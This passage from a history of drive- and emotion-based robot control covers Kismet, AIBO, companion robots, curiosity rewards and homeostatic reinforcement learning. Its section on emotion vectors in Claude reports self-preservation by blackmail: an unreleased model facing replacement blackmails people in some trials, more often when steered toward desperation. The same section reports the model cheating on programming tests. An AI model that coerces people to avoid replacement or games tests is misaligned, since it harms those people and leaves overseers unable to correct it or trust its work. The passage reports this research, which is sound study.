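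Explaining the machinery to children did little to change how they treated the robot. Scassellati spent up to half an hour showing children how Cog worked and let them control it themselves. Turkle (2007) recalls in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that within minutes they were again treating it as a playmate and competing for its attention.

Turkle argues that robots like Kismet press "Darwinian buttons". People evolved among creatures whose eye contact and attention usually meant that somebody was there, so they respond to these signals even when they know the robot is a machine. Requests for care affect them especially strongly, because people become attached to what they look after. She had seen this with the Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy that showed a simple creature on a tiny screen. Turkle sees these attachments as evidence of human vulnerability more than of any ability in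 the machine. People also come to want the robot to care about them, which it cannot do. She worries that they may learn to expect less from relationships, or use a robot to fill a place where a person should be.

She tells of a former colleague, Richard, whom a car accident had left severely disabled. He said that some of his carers had hurt him, including one who had dragged him by his tubes, and that a robot would never do that. He still preferred the cruel carer, because she had a story that he could find out about.

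Breazeal agreed with part of this. In her thesis she wrote that Kismet was not conscious and had no feelings, and in 1999 she warned designers not to give a robot an appearance that raised false expectations. But she thought that robots living among people would need some social and emotional qualities, both to communicate and to look after themselves, and that the question was which ones. She hoped that people might eventually treat such machines as friends instead of appliances.

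Breazeal's main defence of the illusion came from child development. Parents treat a newborn's noises and expressions as meaningful before the baby means anything by them, and their consistent responses help the baby learn how its actions affect other people. She argued that people would likewise have to treat Kismet as fully social before it was. This is a reasonable defence of a robot that learns, but it is weaker for Kismet, which did not learn from the children who believed they were teaching it.

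Turkle's evidence shows strong attachment and some distress after short meetings, but it doesn't show that such robots damage people's other relationships. Her objection also depends on robots having no feelings. Breazeal accepted that Kismet had none, but the question may be harder to settle for later machines.

Breazeal herself had become attached to Kismet. Turkle reports that Breazeal felt a sharp sense of loss when she left the robot behind, and that building another would not have been the same. In the interview *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?* (Jenkins, 2011), Turkle called sociable robots perhaps her greatest continuing disagreement with close colleagues at MIT. Breazeal kept building them and later tried to sell one, Jibo, for the home.

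## AIBO and the companion robots sold after it

In June 1999, while Breazeal was still developing Kismet, Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog whose behaviour also depended on internal needs and simulated emotions. It had four legs, a camera in its head, and sensors for touch and distance. Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues (2003) explain in *エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発* (The Development of the Entertainment Robot AIBO) that Sony started with a pet because safety and reliability problems were holding back useful household robots. Entertainment offered a way around these problems, since the owner of a robot dog that ignores a ball may think it is being stubborn.

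### A model of dog behaviour

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, worked with Masahiro Fujita and other Sony engineers on a model of how a dog chooses what to do. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin writes that a main goal of companion robots is to provide the illusion of life. The team started from published catalogues of domestic dog behaviour and arranged the behaviours in a tree. The tree had 12 groups at the top, such as exploring, feeding, playing, fighting and soliciting care, and more than 140 modules below them, such as whining for attention and pawing.

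The robot first picks a group of behaviours, then a behaviour within it, such as drinking, and finally a movement, such as walking forward. This kind of rigid hierarchy performed slightly worse than drives in Tyrrell's tests.

A patent application on which Arkin is a named inventor gives the rule for choosing. According to Takagi, Fujita and colleagues (2002), in *Method for determining action of robot and robot*, each behaviour gets a score:

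$$\text{score} = \text{motivation} \times \text{stimulus}$$

Motivation comes from the robot's internal state, which has nine "instincts" and 18 emotions, including guilt, spite and jealousy. The instincts function as drives. Hunger is 100 minus the battery's charge, and thirst depends on how fast the charge is changing. The stimulus is a rating of what the robot perceives, such as how close the water is or how delicious the food seems.

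Suppose the battery is at 40%, so hunger is 60, and thirst is 50. Food is some way off and has a rating of 0.4, while water is close and has a rating of 0.9. Eating scores 60 × 0.4 = 24 and drinking scores 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the robot drinks. If drinking lowers its thirst, eating will take the lead once thirst falls below about 27. Drinking could regain the lead soon afterwards, and the robot would dither like Tyrrell's first animals. Sony's design therefore requires a rival behaviour to win by a margin. With an invented margin of 1.5, the robot behaves as follows:

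| Thirst | Drinking score | Eating score | Score eating needs to take over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 24 | 67.5 | Drinks |
| 25 | 22.5 | 24 | 33.75 | Keeps drinking |
| 15 | 13.5 | 24 | 20.25 | Switches to eating |

Takagi and colleagues suggest making the margin depend on the robot's stage of growth. An adult robot would have a larger margin and behave more steadily, while a young one would have a small margin and switch activities more often. Tyrrell had treated this dithering as a fault, but it could make a robot pet seem young.

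Multiplying the two numbers means that thirst alone can't make the robot search for water, a drawback Tyrrell had pointed out. Sony's model gets around this by making exploring a separate group, which can win when nothing else scores well.

Arkin and the Sony team tested a reduced version on a real AIBO in a walled field 120 centimetres square. Coloured circles stood for food, water and the robot's master. The reduced version had three of the 12 groups, eight basic actions, and six needs: nourishment, water, emptying its bladder, rest, curiosity and affection. Each need grew with time and shrank while the robot performed the matching behaviour. When a need was strong but its object was out of view, the robot explored, as intended.

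The test also exposed a fault. When the robot was hungry and could see water but no food, the feeding group won at the top level, because hunger was high and there was something to consume. One level down, no action scored well, because the robot had nothing to eat and was not very thirsty. The team concluded that a better-designed tree would avoid this. Tyrrell had found the same weakness in hierarchies generally.

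Emotions can affect which behaviour the robot selects, and they also change how it performs that behaviour. In an example from the patent application, an angry robot that has decided to eat an apple eats it angrily. The surroundings affect how easily an emotion rises, so the robot gets angry more easily in noisy places and afraid more easily in dark ones.

The engineers also had to deal with failed actions, which matter less in animation. Bruce Blumberg at MIT had used a similar mechanism for animated dogs, which perform an action as soon as the program selects it, but a robot may try to kick a ball and miss because the ball is on a slope. Takagi and colleagues therefore made the robot check its sensors for the result before updating its internal state.

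Fujita later extended the research model to language. The robot learned to associate an object's name with how the robot's internal variables changed when it acted on that object. The name of something that satisfied a need would then remind the robot of both the object and the right way to act on it.

### What ran in the robots that Sony sold

The commercial AIBO had drives and emotions. Fujita and colleagues credit Sony's model of instinct and emotion with making the robot act of its own accord. Other parts of the software moved between states with set probabilities, which made the robot less predictable. Reinforcement learning let owners influence which behaviours it chose. The robot also seemed to grow up as the software updated its behaviour modules, so some of its development came from program changes rather than experience.

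The needs of the commercial robot were simpler than those of the research model. Toshitada Doi, AIBO's creator, listed four instincts in a newspaper article quoted on the website of GATE, a text-processing project at the University of Sheffield. They were to interact with people, look for favourite objects, move around and recharge the battery, which lasted about an hour and a half. Doi also listed six emotions, which were joy, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and discontent. In its manual for a later model, the ERS-7, Sony mentioned five instincts and described instincts and emotions as the basis of the robot's autonomous behaviour.

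These descriptions show that drives affected the product's behavior, but not how the robot combined them with what it saw. The multiplication rule comes from the patent application, and the robots that were sold may have used something simpler.

Arkin describes AIBO's emotions as positions in a three-dimensional space, much like Kismet's. Pleasantness is high when needs such as hunger are within their proper range. Arousal follows a daily rhythm and rises with unexpected events. Confidence depends on how certain the robot is of what it has recognised. Arkin calls AIBO an entertainment robot and says its emotions serve a practical purpose, because consumers are more likely to accept a robot that can express itself emotionally.

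Fujita and colleagues say just as frankly that they wanted owners to feel as if AIBO had instincts and emotions, and to become emotionally involved with it. When Sony added speech recognition, it had AIBO imitate the pitch and loudness of the owner's speech instead of talking, so that people would not expect it to understand more than it did. Breazeal had warned designers about raising such false expectations.

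### Two launches and two endings

Sony's first batches of AIBO were small and sold out within days. Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999) reports that Sony offered 3,000 robots in Japan at 250,000 yen each, only over the internet, and that they sold out in 20 minutes. Another 2,000 went on sale in the United States at $2,500 each. According to *SONY's AIBO (1999)*, a teaching slide from Eindhoven University of Technology, the American robots sold out in four days, and Sony received 135,000 orders for the 10,000 robots of the next model.

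Sony then tried a wider range of prices. It announced a $599 model in May 2002 (Sony, 2002) and priced an upgraded ERS-7 at about $1,900 in 2004 (Sony, 2004). But total sales over nearly seven years only slightly exceeded the early orders. *Sony to stop producing AIBO, the robot dog* (2006) reported sales of more than 150,000 worldwide when the company announced in January 2006 that it would stop production by March. Fortune (2017) gives about the same number for Japan alone, but the 2006 report is more likely to be right.

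Sony was restructuring and wanted a smaller robotics unit. The Los Angeles Times (2006) described AIBO as a niche product that the company was dropping to cut costs. AIBO owners worried about spare parts. Fortune (2018) recounts how some in Japan bought parts on eBay to keep their robots working and held funerals for those that could no longer be repaired.

Sony brought the dog back in January 2018, at 198,000 yen in Japan and nearly $3,000 in the United States. The new robot used cloud computing to develop its personality. Sony's announcement, reproduced in The Tech Revolutionist's *Entertainment Robot “aibo” Announced* (2017), promised natural curiosity and an emotional bond with the family. These phrases could describe a descendant of the old instinct model, but also many other designs.

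The relaunched robot also sold well at first, with 20,000 sold in six months, roughly the first generation's yearly average. But on 25 June 2026, Sony said it would stop selling the robot in Japan once stocks ran out. It was still marketing the dog in the United States then, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). Japan Today (2026) reported that repairs, technical support and the paid cloud plans that store the robots' memories would continue.

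ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) reports that AIBO was sold out and out of production by late November. Sony now repairs robots that owners have given up and places them in hospitals and other institutions. A doctor at one hospital near Tokyo said that AIBO helped persuade reluctant children to be examined. The hospital also uses real dogs, which comfort patients too but need food and care.

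### Jibo, Cozmo, Vector, Moxie and Lovot

Smaller companies had a harder time. Breazeal's company raised more than $3 million from the public in 2014 for Jibo, a tabletop robot with a swivelling body and a round screen, which it delivered in 2017 at $899. Jibo recognised members of a household, took photographs and held short conversations. Its forerunner was Kismet, but it is unclear whether Jibo kept any of Kismet's drives. The company sold its assets in 2018, and the following year Jibos told their owners that the servers they relied on would soon go offline. The Japanese company NTT later bought the technology.

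Anki, a San Francisco company, came closer to the drive-based tradition. Its Cozmo (2016) was a small wheeled robot with an animated face that cost $180, and its successor, Vector (2018), cost $250. Anki advertised Cozmo as having an "emotion engine". A later version of Cozmo's phone app showed levels for energy, repair and play, which ran down until the owner attended to them. Anki had sold about 1.5 million robots by 2018, including toy racing cars, but it closed in 2019 after a funding deal fell through. Digital Dream Labs, a Pittsburgh company, bought the rights to its robots.

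Embodied launched Moxie in 2020 as a robot to help children aged about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. Its face showed emotions, but its main ability was conversation, which came to depend on large language models running on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn, and that Moxie would stop working without its servers. Some parents had to explain this to children who thought of the robot as a friend. Embodied then released software that let technically minded owners run their own server.

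Lovot, from the Tokyo company Groove X, is the closest in spirit to Kismet. It is a warm, soft robot on wheels that asks to be picked up and does no useful work. Groove X presents it as growing attached to people who treat it well, which describes its behavior but doesn't explain how its program selects actions. Lovot went on sale in 2019 for about 300,000 yen plus a monthly fee, and a third version followed in 2024.

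AIBO's early orders show that many people would pay $2,500 for a robot pet, and Anki's sales show a much larger market at a tenth of the price. But Anki's closure shows that large sales may not be enough to pay for development. A robot that depends on servers also keeps costing its maker money after the sale. Sony and Groove X charged for this continuing service. Jibo and Moxie stopped working or lost functions when the companies behind them ran out of money. The fee may not explain the difference, because there are so few cases and Sony is a very large company.

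The closures are much weaker evidence about drives. Cozmo had explicit needs and Moxie relied on language models, yet both of their makers failed when they lost funding. Two of Sony's own robots come closest to an informative comparison. Fujita and colleagues write that Sony intended the ERS-210 mainly as a pet and the ERS-220 mainly for owners to operate by remote control. Separate sales figures would have suggested whether buyers preferred a robot that acted on its own, although the two models also looked different. The published total of 150,000 combines them.

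## Why drive-based and emotion-based control lost ground

Drives and simulated emotions lost their standing as a general way to control robots, mostly to systems that learn. Researchers kept building robots that use them, though, and published more such designs after 2010 than before.

### How far the approach declined

In *A Systematic Literature Review of Decision-Making and Control Systems*, Maroto-Gómez, Alonso-Martín and colleagues (2023) sorted 148 works on autonomous and social robots by how the robot chooses its actions, and counted the designs by decade. Their biologically inspired group covers designs that use emotions, homeostasis, motivation or models of mental functions. Many works belong to more than one group, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

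| Method | 1990s | 2000s | 2010 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologically inspired | 16 (48%) | 16 (42%) | 38 (49%) |
| Learning | 7 (21%) | 13 (34%) | 43 (56%) |
| Probabilistic and classical | 12 (36%) | 13 (34%) | 22 (29%) |
| Fuzzy logic and fixed rules | 7 (21%) | 12 (32%) | 17 (22%) |
| All works | 33 | 38 | 77 |

By this count, biologically inspired control accounted for about half of the field for thirty years, while learning overtook it. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for three works in the 1990s and 30 since 2010. The number of designs with homeostatic variables fell from nine to six, then rose to 24.

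The count probably overstates how widely the approach is used. The team's search terms included "emotion", "affect" and "biologically inspired", and it kept only works that involve people in the robot's decisions. Its members also design such systems. The figure of one half therefore applies to an area of robotics where an expressive machine has an obvious use, and is little evidence about robots in general.

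The record of the conference that began in Paris is less favourable. In 1990, nine of its 62 papers were in the sections on motivation and emotion or on action selection. The 2006 volume, *From Animals to Animats 9* (Nolfi, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2006), had 70 papers. dblp's *SAB 2006* (2006) lists three of them under action selection and 16 under evolution, and shows no section on motivation or emotion. By 2024 the whole meeting had shrunk. *From Animals to Animats 17* (Brock and Krichmar, 2025) included 26 of 30 submissions, and none of the titles mentions motivation or emotion.

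Titles are a crude measure, and one of the 2024 papers, on how energy constraints affect the evolution of predictive behaviour, is close to the old subject. The call for the next meeting, SAB 2026's *CFP*, still lists emotion, motivation and action selection among its topics, and Cañamero is on the programme committee. The wider field of artificial life is also active, and held its 27th conference in Canada in August. Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues (2026) edited the proceedings, *ALIFE 2026*.

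### What other designers took over

Some of the ideas survived under other names. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson compared four traditions of building agents: behaviour-based robots; layered systems that combine planning with fast reactions; programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions; and two general models of human thinking, Soar and ACT-R. She found that all four had come to divide the agent into modules, use a hierarchy to decide which module acts, and include a separate process that watches for important changes and can shift the agent's attention.

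That last process does the job Simon had given to emotion, and the hierarchy settles conflicts between needs. Engineers could therefore keep both functions without mentioning hunger or fear. Bryson regards the convergence as strong evidence that the features are useful, but warns that a useless feature can also spread if it is bundled with useful ones.

Engineers adopted priorities and interrupts from drive-based architectures but mostly left out the drives. For example, a warehouse robot that goes to its charger when the battery falls below 20% has a priority rule. It has no drive, because the pressure to recharge doesn't grow as the charge drops from 60% to 30%.

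Research on motivation also moved into the study of learning. In Paris, Schmidhuber's paper on curiosity was in the section on motivation and emotion. In 2006, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, presented "An Adaptive Robot Motivational System", and the editors put it under learning and adaptation. In a count of section headings, this move would look like a decline in motivation research, although the research continued.

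### The cases compared

The main systems differed in what they could sense, what their designers compared them with and how they coped with new conditions.

| System | What it sensed | Compared with | Under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrrell's best mechanism | Features supplied by the simulator | Rival mechanisms | Score fell sharply when food was scarce |
| Norns | Objects labelled by the game | Nothing | Not measured |
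| Lego robots with a hormone | Bright and dark patches, a rival | The same robot without the hormone | Coped with a rival that defeated the simpler version |
| Gadanho's robot | Simulated obstacles and lights | Several simpler controllers | Not measured for the final design |
| Kismet | Faces, toys, tone of voice | Nothing | Worked with new visitors, but often broke down |
| AIBO research model | Coloured circles | Nothing | Got stuck when hungry with only water in view |

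Most of these weaknesses are documented, but their effect on the field is harder to establish because researchers seldom publish their reasons for abandoning a method. Bryson points out that what developers learn from experience may be hidden in failed projects that nobody wrote up.

**Hand-set parameters** are the best-documented difficulty. Tyrrell gave up trying to tune his mechanisms automatically, Breazeal had to adjust many of Kismet's settings herself, and Grand often could not tell which of his hundreds of settings was causing trouble. The work grows quickly with the number of problems an agent must handle. If the designer has to decide which problem in every pair should take priority, Tyrrell's 13 problems require 78 decisions, and a fourteenth adds 13 more.

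Bryson also tuned Edmund by hand, but it had few parameters and lost little when food became scarce. The trouble therefore seems to come from large numbers of interacting settings rather than from hand tuning itself. This probably limited how far the designs could grow, since the people who hit the limit reported it themselves.

Perception took up much of the effort in physical robots. A drive to find food is of little use to a robot that cannot recognise food. Sony's engineers used coloured circles to stand for food and water, and Grand spent most of his work on Lucy on vision and movement. Computer games avoid this problem because the software can give characters information about their surroundings directly. In *The Sims* (2000), simulated people have needs such as hunger, hygiene and company, and each object carries a list of the needs it can satisfy. The game sold millions of copies,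 so drives worked well commercially where characters did not have to recognise objects for themselves.

Poor perception cannot fully explain the decline, though. Machine vision improved greatly after 2012, when large neural networks began to outperform hand-designed methods. If poor vision had been the only obstacle, drive-based control should then have spread through robotics, but there is little sign that it did outside social robots. Poor perception was a documented obstacle for particular robots and plausibly contributed to the wider decline.

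**Weak evidence** made it hard to argue for the approach. In *An Emotion Theory Approach to Artificial Emotion Systems*, Scheuring and Agah (2014) surveyed 14 systems and asked, among other things, whether emotion improved performance. They reported data comparing agents with and without emotions for only one system, EBDI. For several others, they found no evidence or only an argument that emotion ought to help.

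Even the exception, EBDI, is weaker evidence for emotion-based control than it seems. Its agents had to cover holes with tiles, and other agents told them where the tiles were. An agent became more thankful to an informant that told the truth and more hateful towards one that lied, and it used these emotions to decide whom to believe. Agents with the two emotions covered more holes in a world with one liar and one truth-teller. But the emotions were in effect a running score of each informant's reliability, and an agent that kept such a score without calling it emotion would have done equally well.

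Short trials made the problem worse. Of the 148 works that Maroto-Gómez and colleagues reviewed, 81 tested robots with people in a single session of under an hour. Only seven used long sessions on different days, and none dates from 2010 or later. A system of drives is meant to keep a creature balanced as it gets tired, hungry and bored, so the system has little chance to help in a twenty-minute test. The team also complains that researchers rarely share their code or build on one another's models.

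In 2019, Cañamero still listed measuring progress and assessing what emotions contribute to a system among the field's shared challenges. The lack of good comparisons is therefore well documented. It is only plausible that this lack drove researchers away, since Maroto-Gómez and colleagues found that the number of biologically inspired designs was rising while the tests remained short.

**Emotional display became separate from emotion-based control.** In seven of the 14 systems that Scheuring and Agah describe, emotions served mainly to communicate with people or influence them. Silbot, a Korean companion robot for the elderly, had 128 emotional expressions that combined its face, arms, neck and wheels. Its designers explained how it should perform each expression but not what should make its emotion change. They could improve these expressions without giving Silbot the kind of drives that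 Kismet's facial expressions had depended on.

This separation is documented, and it gave companies a cheaper way to make a robot appealing. It probably reduced interest in drives among people who mainly wanted an expressive product, but it does not explain why engineers with no interest in expression also ignored drives.

Commercial failure explains less of the decline than one might expect. Sony discontinued the first AIBO in 2006, and several later companies closed. These closures may have put off investors, but the number of research designs did not fall. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues counted more than twice as many biologically inspired designs after 2010 as in the decade before, and half of the systems in Scheuring and Agah's survey date from 2008 to 2010.

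**Learned methods** are the most obvious explanation, because they grew as the older approach lost its lead. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind showed that one learning program could play 49 Atari games from the screen image, with the same settings for every game. Hand-built drives had produced nothing comparable. Tyrrell's world could have served as a shared test, but he left learning out of it, and no later contest compared drives with modern learning methods on a common benchmark. There is good evidence that learning spread, but much less evidence that it beat drives in a direct comparison.

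Drives can also be combined with learning from reward. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues assigned 216 labels to 148 works, so many designs combined several methods, and Gadanho's robot used homeostatic variables to supply the reward for learning. Benchmarks may have hurt drives less directly. Drives determine what a creature should want when no score is provided, but for years the most prestigious tests did not require this. An Atari game, for example, comes with a score, so the designer does not have to decide what the player needs.

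### Curiosity, affective computing and trained robots

Research on curiosity revived part of that question. Schmidhuber proposed in 1990 that a program should learn to predict what it will sense next and receive a reward where its predictions are poor, so that it seeks out what it does not yet understand. Reward that comes from the learner's own state of knowledge rather than from an outside task became known as intrinsic motivation.

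Rewarding error has an awkward consequence. Random static on a television is always unpredictable, so a curious machine could watch it forever. Schmidhuber soon changed the reward to improvement in prediction. In simplified form,

$$r_t = e_{t-1} - e_t$$

where *e* is the prediction error. With invented numbers, a robot choosing what to watch would get the following rewards:

| Object | Earlier error | Present error | Reward for error | Reward for improvement |
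|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rolling ball | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Television static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the robot goes to the ball. Once it can predict the ball well, the reward runs out and the robot moves on, so the rule works as a form of boredom.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested this principle in 2007 on an AIBO. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or bash and rewarded it for progress in predicting the effects of its movements. The robot's movements were disorganised at first, but it came to concentrate on particular toys and actions, in an order that nobody had programmed. This kind of curiosity needs fewer hand-set numbers than a hunger drive, because the robot's learning determines when the drive is satisfied. The designer still has to choose what the robot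 predicts and over what period to measure its progress.

Curiosity then helped learning programs with one of their worst benchmarks. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points, and DeepMind's 2015 program scored almost none. In 2018 a team at OpenAI gave its program a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the program beat the average human score. This is the clearest case of absorption, since a designed motive improved a learning program on a shared benchmark. Researchers also rewrote the older idea of homeostasis as a reward function.

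Research on emotion shifted away from controlling machines. In 1995 Rosalind Picard of MIT coined the term "affective computing" for work on computers that recognise, express or influence emotion. Much of this work concerns the user's emotions, so the machine needs none of its own. An example in Scheuring and Agah's survey is a Japanese conversation program from 2009 that used web searches to judge whether a user's emotion suited the situation. If a user reported winning a prize and feeling bored, the program replied that they should be happy. The program had no drives and modelled only the user's emotions.

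The newest robot controllers usually get their goals from people. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, was a single neural network that turned a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The company trained it on text and images from the web as well as on recordings of robots. In unfamiliar situations, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which had not learned from the web. Training thus reduced two of the old problems, perception and hand tuning. But RT-2 had no internal way to choose a goal, so it had no task unless someone gave it an instruction.

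### Emotion representations that nobody designed

Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, and a writer's emotions help to predict what they will write. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

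They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each point in the text. Each emotion's pattern, or vector, is its average activity minus the average for all emotions:

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k}\bar a_k$$

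The team also removed components that appear in emotionally neutral text. They then gave the model messages that differed only in a number, to check that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user reported taking a larger, more dangerous dose of a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The vectors also affect behaviour. The team had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. It then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its internal activations while it read about some of the options. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities start out equally rated and one gains 212 points, the model would choose that one about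 77% of the time.

In another experiment, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an affair that it could use for blackmail. It used blackmail in 22% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to zero. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

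Desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Breazeal had tied Kismet's face to its internal state, but no one designed such a link in Claude. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors for warning signs, and cautions that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide its internal representations.

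Other work reports similar patterns. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes work by Wang and colleagues that traced emotional expression to particular components of language models, which the essay calls "emotion circuits". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models from five families. Steering the emotion representations changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but it had odd side effects, such as a multilingual model switching to Chinese.

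Researchers disagree about whether these are simulated emotions in the older sense. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think Anthropic found learned concepts of emotion. In their view, a real functional emotion reorganises a system for a while. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue that Claude's vectors influence its output as any other feature of the context would. By this standard, some robots of the 1990s came closer to having emotions than Claude does. Velásquez's fear program changed perception, attention and movement together, and the hormone in Cañamero's Lego robots altered what they perceived until the hormone faded.

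The objection is strong about duration but weaker about attention. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can access emotions it represented earlier in a conversation. During a failing programming task, activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests, which at least resembles an emotional episode. A language model's attention depends on its internal activity, so steering that activity could change what the model attends to, and researchers could measure this directly.

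Sofroniew and colleagues expect that language models also learn concepts of drives such as hunger and fatigue, but these seldom influence an AI assistant outside role play. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish a system's own states from borrowed concepts. The system's own states should track its history and circumstances in a way that human text cannot fully explain. AIBO's hunger passed easily because it depended on the robot's battery. The closest case in Claude occurred during a long programming session, when the "desperate" vector became active as the model detected that it was using up its allowance of text. The shortage was real, but the model could have learned from human stories that running out of something is a reason to despair.

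## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: drives rewritten as a reward function

Norns learned from chemical reactions that turned a falling drive into reward, and Gadanho's robot learned from a hand-built score of its well-being. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) replaced such rules with a single definition, under which an event is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the animal's drive. Keramati and Gutkin had first outlined this definition in 2011.

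Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain animal behavior rather than build robots. Theories of reinforcement learning described how an animal learns to get reward but treated the reward as given. Theories of homeostasis described how the body corrects a deficit, but not how an animal learns the long series of actions that leads to food. Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward joins the two, and some researchers now see it as a way to give machines safe motives.

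### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes the body as a list of variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each variable *h<sub>i</sub>* has a set point *h<sub>i</sub>*\*, the value at which the body should hold it. The drive is a measure of how far the whole body is from its set points:

$$D(H) = \Bigl(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Bigr)^{1/m}$$

The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

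$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With a single variable and exponents of *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 20 units.

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

For a norn, only the side effects of eating could make a meal unpleasant. Here the formula itself punishes overeating.

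When there are several variables, the exponents determine how needs affect one another. Suppose an animal is 20 units short of water and drinks exactly that much. If it has no other need, its reward is 400. If it is also 40 units short of food, its drive falls only from about 1,649 to 1,600, so the same drink gives a reward of about 49. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents with this property because hunger suppresses animals' interest in sex, and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus. A large deficit therefore gets roughly the priority it would have under winner-take-all, but smaller needs still affect the reward.

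The formula has no weights for a designer to set, but the choice of units has the same effect. Measuring temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes every temperature deviation ten times larger. A robot's designer still has to decide how many degrees of overheating are as bad as a half-empty battery.

### The role of discounting

Like Wilson's ZCS, most reinforcement learning programs discount later rewards, by a factor *γ* below 1 for each step of delay. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with discounting, an animal that maximises its reward also minimises its drive over time. In discrete steps, the reason is that

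$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The animal cannot change its starting drive *D*<sub>0</sub>, so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low, preferably soon.

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Suppose it starts at 60, with a set point of 100. It can go to 80 and then 100, or it can starve down to 40 first. Both routes earn 1,600, because the reward for recovering cancels the punishment for starving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route earns 1,560 and the detour 1,204. Keramati and Gutkin compare the animal to a walker on a hill who wants to spend the next hour as low as possible. A walker who cares more about the near future goes straight down.

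### Agents that keep themselves in balance

In one simulation, a signal came an hour before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The agents learned to start warming themselves at the signal, before their temperature fell, as real animals do.

Another simulation bears on Tyrrell's worry that an animal learning from scratch would die at its first cliff. An agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, because each small move away brought a small punishment. Among 100,000 such agents, observed for 1,500 steps each, the furthest any strayed was 61 units. This is reassuring about dangers that build up gradually, such as hunger, but an animal walking toward a cliff receives no small punishments before it reaches the edge.

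Konidaris and Barto (2006) had already based a robot's reward on drives in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) says they weighted the drives with coefficients that changed over time to show which had priority, and objects that animals work out their priorities internally. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, the size of the deficit sets the priority. This is neater, but it still depends partly on the designer's judgement in choosing the units.

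*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes the theory as a basis for future AI and autonomous robots. So far, the experiments most relevant to safety come from very small simulated worlds.

### When agents helped each other

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked when an agent that looks after itself will also look after another agent. They modeled their simplest environment on an experiment in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it through a mesh with a monkey that had none.

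Each simulated agent has high or low energy. High energy drops to low with a 10% chance at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor:

- The first has only its own drive.
- The second can also see the partner's energy.
- The third cannot see it, but half of the partner's drive is added to its own.
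- The fourth has both the sight and the added drive.

In this world an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. If the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low, the rules give the following expected drives after one step:

| Drive that the possessor minimises | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own plus half of its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

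A possessor with only its own drive should always eat, because passing the food risks a drop in its energy. Seeing that the partner is hungry does not change either number in the first row. With the added drive, passing is much better unless both agents are low on energy. The possessor then does better to feed itself first.

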